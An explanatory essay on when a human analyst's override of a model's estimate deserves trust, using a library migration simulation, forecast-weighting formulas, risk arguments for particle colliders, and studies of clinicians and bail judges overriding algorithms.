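# When to trust an analyst who overrules a model's estimate, with application to AI forecasts and evaluation reports

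## What it means to overrule a model's estimate

Overriding a model means using a figure or choice other than the one it gave. For example, a bail judge might detain a defendant whose risk score favored release, or a loan officer might approve an applicant whom the bank's formula rejected. A forecaster might run her own simulation of AI progress and publish a later date than the simulation gave. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), written for banks supervised by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), defines an override as a case where users' expert judgment leads to model output being "ignored, altered, or reversed". It says to expect overrides with virtually any model.

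A model estimate is a number or probability produced by an explicit procedure, such as a formula, a statistical fit, a simulation or an AI system. Regulators define "model" differently. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US bank supervisors issued jointly in April, limits the term to complex quantitative methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and generative AI. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) uses a broader definition, which includes methods whose inputs are expert judgments and whose outputs are qualitative. The broader definition suits the study of overrides better, because people also overrule spreadsheets and chatbots.

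### A small example

A hypothetical library is moving its catalogue to new software. Staff must export the old records, clean them, and then load and test them in the new system. The people who know each job estimate a short, a usual and a long duration for it. They also agree that any job has a 20 percent chance of taking the short time, a 50 percent chance of taking the usual time and a 30 percent chance of taking the long time.

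| Step | Short (20%) | Usual (50%) | Long (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export records | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Clean records | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Load and test | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

The analyst is the person who reads the model's estimate and may change it or set it aside. She expects the move to take ten weeks, based on adding the usual durations (3 + 4 + 3). Ten weeks is her first view, meaning what she believed before she saw the model's workings.

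A simulation is a model that a computer runs forward, often many times with random inputs. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the three steps. A draw below 0.2 makes the step short, a draw between 0.2 and 0.7 gives it the usual length, and anything higher makes it long. Draws of 0.41, 0.88 and 0.13 mean three weeks of export, eight of cleaning and two of loading. The computer records 13 weeks and starts again. After ten thousand runs, the median, or middle, finish time is 12 weeks. About 36 percent of the runs finish by week 10, 80 percent finish by week 14, and just under 3 percent take the full 19 weeks.

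The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, illustrates the same technique with a schedule for building a house. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, the ordinary schedule gives each task a single duration and ends on February 10. In the simulation, the expected finish is February 25, and the chance of finishing by February 10 is about 7 percent.

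Some of the gap between an analyst and a simulation can be sampling noise. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) use random draws to estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.785. Two sets of 100 draws gave 0.816 and 0.773, while two sets of 10,000 gave 0.785 and 0.787. In the library's case, a simulation of only 100 runs would occasionally return a median of 11 or 13 weeks. With 10,000 runs, sampling noise is too small to explain the two-week gap between the analyst and the model.

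### Keeping, accepting or tracing

The analyst can keep her first view and tell the library board ten weeks, accept the model's estimate and tell them twelve, or find out what that estimate is based on before deciding.

An estimate's dependencies are the inputs, assumptions and steps that produce it. The table shows some of the dependencies of the library's estimate, which are the nine durations and the three percentages. It omits others, such as the simulation's assumptions that the steps run strictly one after another and that a bad export does not change the chance of the cleaning going badly. The FDIC guidance divides a model into input, processing and reporting components, which is a useful list of places to look for faults. A chart that labels the 80 percent date as the median, for example, would be a fault in the reporting component.

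Tracing means following an estimate back through its dependencies. An analyst can do this with a simulation because its results follow from its assumptions. Beisbart and Norton hold that a simulation, even one that uses random numbers, is an elaborate argument that makes no new contact with the world, and that a patient enough observer could follow every step. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* argues that simulations are better understood as surrogate experiments, carried out knowingly on the wrong kind of object. But it also grants that they respect the logic of valid argument, which is all an analyst needs to trace a result.

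Nobody follows ten thousand runs by hand. The practical method is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one dependency at a time and watching the result. In 1991 Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, recommended it as a way to focus attention, with the test for any detail being whether it is likely to change the decision. For the library it gives this:

| Change to the model | Median | 80% of runs finish by | Chance of finishing by week 10 |
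|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | week 14 | 36% |
| Long cleaning takes 5 weeks, not 8 | 11 weeks | week 13 | 43% |
| Each step runs long 10% of the time, not 30% (usual rises to 70%) | 10 weeks | week 12 | 73% |
| One draw decides all three steps, so they run short, usual or long together | 10 weeks | week 19 | 70% |

Shortening the worst single step closes only half the gap. Changing the chance of trouble closes all of it. Changing the unstated assumption that trouble strikes each step independently also closes it, but leaves a 30 percent chance that the work takes 19 weeks. The analyst now knows what she and the model disagree about, if anything. Her revised view is what she believes after this work.

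### What tracing can end in

She may find a fault in the model. Perhaps the staff said 10 percent and someone typed 30, in which case the median should be ten weeks and her first view was right. The decision analyst Max Henrion lists the usual faults in *What to do when your model results are ridiculous*, published on the site of Lumina, a company that sells modelling software. They include a mistyped formula, badly formatted data, and dividing by a conversion constant instead of multiplying by it. A gross fault is a bug, wrong input or wrong assumption large enough to make an estimate useless. Unlike the ordinary noise in any estimate, it can't be fixed by averaging or fine adjustment, so someone has to find and repair it.

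She may instead find the mistake in her own reasoning. If the 30 percent is right and the steps go wrong independently, the chance that none of them runs long is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Her ten-week estimate assumed that none would. She had added the most likely lengths of the three steps and treated the total as the middle of the range, when it sits well towards the early end. Planners make a related mistake with tasks that run side by side. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes two testing paths that each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, which leaves a 36 percent chance for the milestone that needs both.

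A simulation built from people's own beliefs can still surprise them. Currie, in *The Argument from Surprise*, attributes such surprises to combining different parts of what we already know. Every number in the library's table was available before the computer ran, but nobody had combined them.

Henrion's own example comes from the 1980s, when he and a colleague each built a program to advise apple growers on diseased trees, both drawing on the knowledge of the plant pathologist Daniel Cooley. When the colleague's program disagreed with Cooley, the colleague changed its rules until it agreed. Henrion's program kept recommending that growers replace trees that Cooley would have treated with fungicide. Henrion checked the probabilities and costs with Cooley, who confirmed them. Cooley changed his mind after Henrion explained that, by Cooley's own figures, few trees were both infected and still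 healthy enough to be worth saving. *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering* (Henrion and Cooley, 1987) describes the two attitudes behind the programs, one treating human reasoning as the ideal to copy and the other treating it as unreliable and open to improvement. The story is weak evidence because it reports that the expert was persuaded but not whether orchards became healthier, and the firm that published it has an interest in stories where the model turns out to be right. It does show how tracing a disagreement can reveal a fault in the analyst's thinking, since Cooley revised his intuition after confirming the model's inputs.

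Sometimes the analyst traces the disagreement through the durations, the percentages, the code and the assumption of independence, finds no error, and still estimates ten weeks. She may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks. For example, she may know that the library has just hired the person who ran the same kind of move in the next county. Or she may have only a feeling she cannot explain.

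Tracing an estimate also tends to stop at the inputs. An analyst can inspect every step of the computation, but not how someone arrived at a duration they gave in an interview. GAO notes this weakness in three-point estimates. When a construction manager gives six days as the worst case for hanging drywall, the figure may cover late materials, slow labour, bad weather, a last-minute design change or some mixture of them, and the manager may have added a margin for the unknown as well. The analyst can't tell which from the number alone. If she doubts it, she can ask the manager again or accept a gap between her estimate and the model's that she can neither justify nor dismiss. How much weight that gap deserves depends on the track records of the analyst and the model, which she can't learn by inspecting this one estimate more closely.

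### Outputs, inputs and goals

Suppose the analyst settles on ten weeks. She can get that figure into the report to the board in two ways, which commit her to different things.

The analyst can override the output, writing ten weeks where the model gives twelve, with the difference resting on her judgment. Or she can change an input, lowering the chance of trouble from 30 percent to 10, and run the simulation again. The median comes out at ten weeks either way, but the changed input is a claim about the world that a colleague can check against the library's past projects. It also changes other parts of the forecast. The chance of finishing by week 10 is now 73 percent, though she may have meant only that ten weeks was about as likely as not, and the 80 percent date moves from week 14 to week 12. If she doesn't believe those figures, the lower chance of trouble wasn't her real reason for choosing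 ten weeks. An output override doesn't commit her to any of these other claims, so it is easier to apply and harder to argue with. It is also the only honest course when she can't say which dependency is wrong.

Bank supervisors accept both kinds of adjustment. The FDIC guidance lets banks account for uncertainty by making inputs or calculations more severe, or by using judgment to change the output. It warns that in a complex model, the effect of a change meant to be cautious may not be obvious. Changing the inputs can also be a way of overriding the output. An analyst who adjusts the percentages until the median is ten has learned nothing from the model and has presented her own judgment as its result.

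People sometimes depart from a model's estimate without disagreeing about the facts. The library's director might accept the whole spread of dates and still announce week 14, because a broken promise would embarrass him more than a slow project. Similarly, GAO points out that a contractor who wants 70 percent certainty would promise the house for March 2, later than the expected date. Decision theory keeps the two parts of such a choice separate, using probabilities for what a person believes and, as Henrion and colleagues explain, utilities for what the person wants.

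An observer who sees only the decision can easily confuse disputing an estimate with preferring a different decision based on it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates the two for bail judges, who must decide which defendants to release before trial. Suppose ten defendants are ranked by risk score, and an algorithm would release the seven with the lowest scores. One judge releases the eight lowest. She has overridden a recommendation, but she accepts the scores and prefers a higher release rate. An algorithm set to release eight people would have picked the same eight. Another judge also releases seven, but he disputes the predictions by detaining a low scorer and releasing a high scorer. His skill can be tested by comparing how many of his seven, and how many of the algorithm's, go on to miss court or face a new arrest. The number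 of releases must be the same in such a comparison, because otherwise the first judge would look like a poor predictor merely for being lenient.

### Why tracing might not help

An analyst who has looked inside the model may still do no better than one who hasn't. This can happen in at least two ways, and the library has examples of both.

Suppose the model has two faults. The 30 percent should have been 10, which makes the estimate two weeks too late, and the model omits two weeks of staff training at the end, which makes it two weeks too early. The faults cancel, so the estimate of twelve weeks is correct. The analyst, who expected ten, looks for what is making the date so late. She corrects the percentage, sees the median fall to ten and stops. Each step was sound, but her revised estimate is worse than the original because the training is still missing. Users are less inclined to challenge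 a result that works to their advantage, according to the FDIC guidance, and that makes this mistake likely. The Federal Reserve therefore wants the people who challenge a model to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

The opposite danger is that an analyst abandons a good estimate because she gave a bad argument for it. Suppose the analyst's estimate of ten weeks really came from having managed five such moves, and the sum of usual durations was just the reason she gave. Tracing shows that adding the durations was a mistake, so she switches to twelve. But if one underlying cause makes all the steps run long together, the median is ten, and her experience had taught her something that was missing from both the model and her explanation.

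Whether tracing is worthwhile depends on how often it corrects an error, and how often it leads the analyst to abandon a correct view or she stops at the first fault that suits her. She can test this by comparing her first view, the model's unadjusted estimate and her revised view with the actual outcomes over many cases. Tracing is worth the effort where the revised view comes closest. If her first view does just as well, the tracing was unnecessary, and if the model's estimate is more accurate than either view, she should have left it alone.

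## What a gap between analyst and model is evidence of

The catalogue move happens only once, so nobody can measure how far the analyst or the simulation usually misses. Suppose the same library also staffs its desks using two forecasts of each day's visitors, one from a model and one from the analyst. After a year of checking both against the door counter, the library knows that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 visitors, so about two thirds of its forecasts land within 10 of the true count. The analyst's errors have a standard deviation of 15. Neither runs high or low on average.

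The model predicts 200 for tomorrow, and the analyst expects 180. Both are estimates of the same count, so the gap of 20 is the difference between their errors. The library needs to know how much of that gap comes from the model's error.

### Two noisy instruments

Suppose the library uses a weighted average of the two forecasts, with weight w on the analyst and 1 − w on the model. Write σa for the size of the analyst's errors, σm for the size of the model's, and ρ for the error correlation. The correlation is 0 when the two sets of errors are unrelated, and 1 when analyst and model always miss in the same direction and in proportion. The variance (squared standard deviation) of the average's error is then

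w²σa² + (1 − w)²σm² + 2w(1 − w)ρσaσm

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w = (σm² − ρσaσm) / (σa² + σm² − 2ρσaσm)

If the errors are unrelated, w is 100/325, or about 0.31, and the library should plan for 194 visitors. On average, w is also the share of the gap that comes from the model's error. When the model's estimate is 20 visitors higher than the analyst's, the best guess is that the model is about 6 too high and the analyst about 14 too low.

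The analyst is the worse forecaster of the two, but she still earns almost a third of the weight because her errors often cancel part of the model's. The benefit shrinks as their errors become more alike:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the analyst | Typical error of the best mix | Typical error of a 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
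| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

The analyst adds nothing when the correlation between her errors and the model's reaches σm/σa, here 0.67. Her forecast then behaves like the model's with extra noise, and her disagreements have no connection with the model's mistakes. Above 0.67 her weight turns negative, so the library would do best to move its forecast away from hers, though it would need a long record before acting on that. Some correlation is almost unavoidable, because both forecasters may rely on last year's counts and a sudden storm will make both forecasts too high.

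*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that forecasts events, describes a case where adding a weaker source improved the forecast. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. The best-fitting weighted average of the two gave the system a weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106 on questions held out of the fit. On a second benchmark, the system scored 0.075 and the market price scored 0.097, and mixing in the market price made the system's forecasts slightly worse. Even with 1,610 questions, the 95 percent interval for the weight of 0.33 ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so a library with one year of door counts shouldn't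 expect to know its own weight to two decimal places.

### Misjudging the weights

People who combine a model's estimate with their own view rarely calculate anything like w. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common mistake called correlation neglect, in which a person treats advice as independent of what they already know. A doctor might count a test result twice by adding it to an AI recommendation that already reflects it. In the visitor example, an analyst whose errors correlate with the model's at 0.5 should get a weight of 0.14. If she ignores the correlation and uses 0.31, the combined estimate does slightly worse than the model's alone.

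The harm this does depends on overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. With little overlap, advice helps even someone who neglects correlation. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI leaves the person worse off than no advice, and only a much stronger AI makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

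That mathematical result assumes an idealised mistake, but radiologists seem to make a similar one. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. An analyst who is overconfident in her own information and ignores the correlation sets σa too low and ρ at zero. In the visitor example, each of these errors increases the weight she gives her own estimate.

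A cruder method is to average the two estimates. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting situations and found that combining model and manager beat either alone in all five. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was 0.09 (16 percent) higher than that of the better of the two. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed weighting the model and manager equally. The formula gives this rule some support, because when the two have equal error sizes, the best weight is 0.5 whatever the correlation between their errors. The library analyst's errors are 50 percent larger than the model's, so an equal mix beats the model alone only if that correlation is below 0.25.

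When past cases have known answers, there is no need to rely on a rule of thumb. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) investigates what makes combinations of human and machine classifications work. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* presents a method that estimates the sizes of both errors and the correlation between them from data.

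### Reconciling two probabilities

One-off events leave no record from which to learn the weights. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) nevertheless treated the mind as an instrument for measuring uncertainty, much as a ruler measures length. It proposed adjusting probabilities that contradict one another until they are consistent, as a surveyor adjusts angles and distances that contradict plane geometry. The surveyor has the easier job because he can measure again, while a person asked twice for the same probability tends to remember the first answer.

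One of their examples is the chance of a major energy crisis in the United States within a decade. An assessor first estimates it directly at 0.70. He then splits the question according to whether effective new solar technology arrives, which he gives a 0.5 chance. He puts the chance of a crisis at 0.5 if it arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, which implies 0.65 overall. If his three judgments about the crisis are equally noisy, the 0.65 has half the variance of the direct 0.70 because it averages two of them. It therefore gets twice the weight, and the reconciled probability is 0.67.

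If the errors are independent, the reconciled figure has three times the precision (one divided by the variance) of the original 0.70. But the same person is considering many of the same facts each time, so his errors probably correlate. With correlations of 0.5, the reconciled figure is still 0.67, but its precision is only one and a half times the original's. When an analyst checks her hunch against a model built from her own beliefs, ignoring the correlation may barely change her estimate but make her far too confident in it.

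Lindley and colleagues distinguish between making a person's beliefs consistent and deciding, as an observer, what to conclude from them. The observer needs to know the person's record. If a forecaster always gives rain a 60 percent chance before wet days and a 40 percent chance before dry ones, an observer who knows this and hears "60 percent" can be sure of rain. Averaging people's estimates can also lose information. Suppose two people start from even odds and each reaches 70 percent using separate evidence. Their combined evidence supports about 84 percent, but any average of their estimates is 70 percent.

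Lindley and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote that when opinions conflict "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones" and complained that no theory explained what "sure" meant. They suggested asking people for a range around each number and giving less weight to those with wide ranges. The weights then depend on people's opinions of their own accuracy, which the finding about overconfidence gives some reason to doubt.

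### When the gap points to a fault

The errors so far have been ordinary noise. A gross fault, such as the model loading the wrong month's calendar or the analyst thinking of the wrong week, tends to produce a much larger gap. If the analyst's and the model's errors in the visitor example are unrelated, the ordinary gap has a standard deviation of √(10² + 15²), or about 18. Suppose that one of them has a gross fault on 5 percent of days, and that gaps on those days have a standard deviation of 60.

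Under a normal curve with standard deviation s, the relative likelihood of a gap g is (1/s) × exp(−g²/2s²). For a gap of 20, this is 0.030 on an ordinary day and 0.016 on a faulty one. The gap is about half as likely on a faulty day, so the chance of a fault falls from 5 percent to about 3. For a gap of 60, the values are 0.0002 and 0.0101. The gap is about 47 times as likely on a faulty day, and multiplying the starting odds of 5 to 95 by 47 gives a 71 percent chance of a fault.

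The chance of a fault climbs steeply in between. Any gap below about 29 visitors is evidence against a fault. The chance is 13 percent at a gap of 40 and 99 percent at a gap of 80. Correlated errors make the same gap more suspicious, because forecasters who usually err in the same direction should rarely be far apart. With a correlation of 0.5, ordinary gaps have a standard deviation of only 13, and a gap of 40 means a 47 percent chance of a fault.

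The answer depends on the starting figure of 5 percent, which is an assumption. Starting from 1 percent, a gap of 60 gives only a 32 percent chance. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) lists error rates that might inform the choice, but they range widely. Audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88 percent. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results were flawed. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that top ones do. The higher figures overstate the rate of gross faults, because most of the statistical flaws were rounding and transcription slips, and a spreadsheet with a wrong cell may still give a usable total.

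The size of the gap doesn't show whether the model or the analyst is at fault. If model faults have been four times as common as analyst faults, the 71 percent splits into 57 percent for the model and 14 percent for the analyst. Averaging the two estimates works badly here. With the model at 200 and the analyst at 140, the weighted average is about 182, which is probably far from the correct value whichever one is wrong. To find the error, someone has to trace both figures back to their sources.

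A third forecast with independent errors would also help, since agreement between two of the three would suggest that the other is wrong. Lindley returned to combining several people's opinions in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983), where he showed the advantages of using a t-distribution instead of a normal curve. A t-distribution assigns more probability to extreme errors, so an opinion far from all the others has less influence on the combined estimate.

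### Very small probabilities

Some risk estimates are so small that the chance of a gross fault matters more than the estimate. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the whole probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

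Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case. The possibility of a flaw alone adds one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. An analyst who replaces one in a billion with one in a million therefore needn't dispute any particular line of the report.

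Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimate.

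The safety case did have a gap. It relied on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005, five years after the collider started running. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. The episode supports the claim that expert safety arguments contain flaws, but it doesn't suggest that a flaw makes disaster likely.

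The total risk depends heavily on how likely disaster is if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea of that value. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example would be only two in a billion. They say that anyone who uses a very low value has to argue for it. For the Large Hadron Collider, they imagine a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths and a safety case with a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. For the collider to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent.

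They also consider the objection that doubt about an argument could lower a probability as easily as raise it. That is true in general, but an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall. The correction hardly changes a moderate estimate, and might move 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their own argument is wrong, an estimate of one in a billion rises to about one in ten million.

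According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. At that level, practically all the remaining risk is that the argument is wrong, so lowering the estimate further doesn't help. A second argument reduces that risk if it can fail only for different reasons. Mangano and Steven Giddings argue that any black holes should evaporate at once, and that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to do. Even if both claims are wrong, the long survival of dense stars limits how dangerous the black holes could be, because cosmic rays would have made the same ones there.

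### Unease as a reason to revise

Analysts often object to a result before they can say what is wrong with it. *A theory of requisite decision models* (Phillips, 1984) treats that unease as a reason to develop the model further. The people who own the problem build the model with the help of specialists, and sensitivity analysis brings out new intuitions about the problem. The model is "requisite", or sufficient for the decision, once no new intuitions arise.

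*Requisite decision modelling* (Phillips, 1982), an earlier case study, describes a company that could keep making an old product, which the government might ban, or launch an improved one, which might lose sales to competitors using microchips. The directors tried more and more pessimistic assumptions until the model favoured the old product. By then none of them believed all the assumptions, which was a reason to prefer the improved product.

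This gives the analyst a way to work on a gap she can't explain, but the process stops when the people involved run out of intuitions. That may happen because the model is adequate or because it now gives the answer they wanted. The analyst in the catalogue example closed her gap by correcting one of two faults that had cancelled each other out, which made her estimate worse.

### One weight for every case

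A weight on the analyst's disagreement with the model can be right on average and still be wrong on most days. If she knows that a school is bringing 40 children tomorrow and the model has no record of the visit, the best forecast is 240 when the model forecasts 200. Applying her usual weight of 0.31 to the difference would raise the forecast only to 212. When she has no such information, 0.31 may be too high, because her disagreement is then mostly noise.

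*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's using constant weights, whether or not they knew something useful that it lacked. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

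Average weights can't reveal this problem. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who received a single recommendation moved between 38 and 44 percent of the way towards it on average, with little difference between AI systems and a human expert. Either careful case-by-case judgment or a fixed habit could produce those averages. The result also doesn't contradict Blattberg and Hoch, because a fixed average of the manager's and the model's estimates can be more accurate than either alone and still leave much of the manager's knowledge unused.

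In a second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong showed participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it calculated its predictions, and prediction error fell by 25 percent. A third experiment steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34 percent. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly recommends asking the analyst how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for what she knows and it doesn't use, instead of asking her for a rival forecast. It argues on theoretical grounds that people's random errors make the rival forecast the less accurate input. An analyst who answers "add 40 for the school visit" contributes that adjustment without adding the other random errors in her own forecast.

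The analyst can answer that way only if she knows what the model leaves out. A hunch with no stated reason is harder to convert into an adjustment, and how large an adjustment it deserves depends partly on whether she has practiced regularly with quick feedback.

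## Overrides that draw on information the model lacks

Overriding the model is easy for the library analyst who knows that 40 schoolchildren are coming tomorrow. Most people who override a model rely on a messier mixture of facts, impressions and recent memories, only some of which is relevant to the outcome.

### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the ideal case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' judgment with simple statistical rules. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance of his going near zero, despite the table.

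Few facts are as decisive as a broken leg. Suppose a forecaster must say whether Glotz will go out on Friday, and scores a point for each correct answer. He goes out nine Fridays in ten, so the forecaster should answer no only if new evidence raises the chance that he stays home above half. The odds that he stays home start at 1 to 9, so the evidence must be more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays home as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. But suppose he merely looks tired, and that this is twice as common on Fridays when he stays home. The odds become 2 to 9, or an 18 percent chance that he stays home, and a forecaster who overrode the table would be wrong more than four times out of five.

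Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice facts like the broken leg. He also insisted on checking how often their predictions were right across all their cases, and Recht argues that this way of scoring favours the rule almost by definition. Suppose 100 parole applicants have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A rule that predicts none will reoffend is right 70 times. A clinician who guesses which 30 will reoffend is right about 58 times. She can beat the rule only if she has facts that help distinguish those who will reoffend from those who won't, but Meehl's question assumed that clinician and rule had the same data.

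Early results favoured the rule. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who had come before the Illinois parole board, giving each man a point for every favourable factor on a list of 21. The score was right for 86 percent of the men it marked as safe and 51 percent of those it marked as likely violators. The corresponding figures were 85 and 30 percent for one prison psychiatrist and 80 and 51 percent for another, although both could answer "uncertain" for hard cases and the score had no such option.

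*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled later studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and clinicians were substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews, where one might expect them to learn relevant facts that the rule lacked.

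Medicine has a more even record. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 124 comparisons of how well doctors and models sorted patients by prognosis. Models did better in 25 percent, doctors did better in 28 percent, and the rest showed no significant difference. Nearly all the underlying studies had a high risk of bias. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found that diagnostic rules and clinicians missed similar shares of cases in 78 percent of comparisons.

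All these studies compare a person's unaided answer with a rule's. Someone who overrides a rule has already seen its answer and may know things it leaves out, so the record of unaided clinicians can't settle whether her overrides improve on the rule.

### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail judges are much closer to an analyst who overrules a model. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 of them in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, and recommends detaining about 16 percent of defendants. Judges see its scores and recommendation. They detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested again before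 the case ends.

One cannot simply count the good and bad overrides here, because when a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes the worst or the best about the detained defendants.

The court's rota offers a way around this. Judges work shifts, so the choice of judge for a defendant arrested at a given time and place is close to random, and over many cases all the judges see much the same mix of people. If one judge released everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those people would be the rate that the algorithm's own rule produces at that cut-off, and it would apply to every other judge's defendants too.

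Such a judge doesn't exist for every cut-off, so the researchers estimated what she would have seen:

1. They took all the defendants below a cut-off and, for each judge, plotted the share released against the misconduct rate among those released.
2. They fitted a straight line through the 62 points and read off its value at a release rate of 100 percent. For the defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing, about 84 percent of the total, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent. For all defendants it gives 14.7 percent.
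3. They repeated this at other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from about 70 percent upwards.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 84 percent of defendants and 16 percent of those released commit misconduct. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release, 13.8 percent of them would have committed misconduct, so the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by about 2.2 percentage points.

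On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. Random selection would produce a misconduct rate of about 14.7 percent however many people were released, since a random group of defendants resembles the whole.

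Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9 percent to nearly 15 percent, but it would also have increased the total number of cases, which weakens the argument for doing so. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, so there were about 13 cases of misconduct for every 100 people who came before them. Releasing everybody would have raised that to nearly 15.

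The claim about drawing lots is the least certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the claim that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The method also relies on extending a line beyond where some of the judges are. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the outcomes most favourable to the judges beyond that point, at least 87 percent still did worse than the algorithm. Weighting offences by their cost to society gave 91 percent, which makes it unlikely that the judges were accepting missed court dates in order to prevent violence. Angelova and colleagues report the same main findings in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

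Some judges are better at this than others, and luck doesn't explain most of the difference. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and after allowing for statistical noise, the correlation between performance in the two halves was 0.64.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues found that better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores, and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which judges would be better. Only a background in law enforcement did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

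*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, divides the influences on a judge's prediction into three kinds: recorded facts, which the algorithm also has; case-specific facts it lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo; and noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a striking but uninformative detail. A judge who overrides the algorithm because of noise may feel just as well informed as one who has spotted a gang tattoo.

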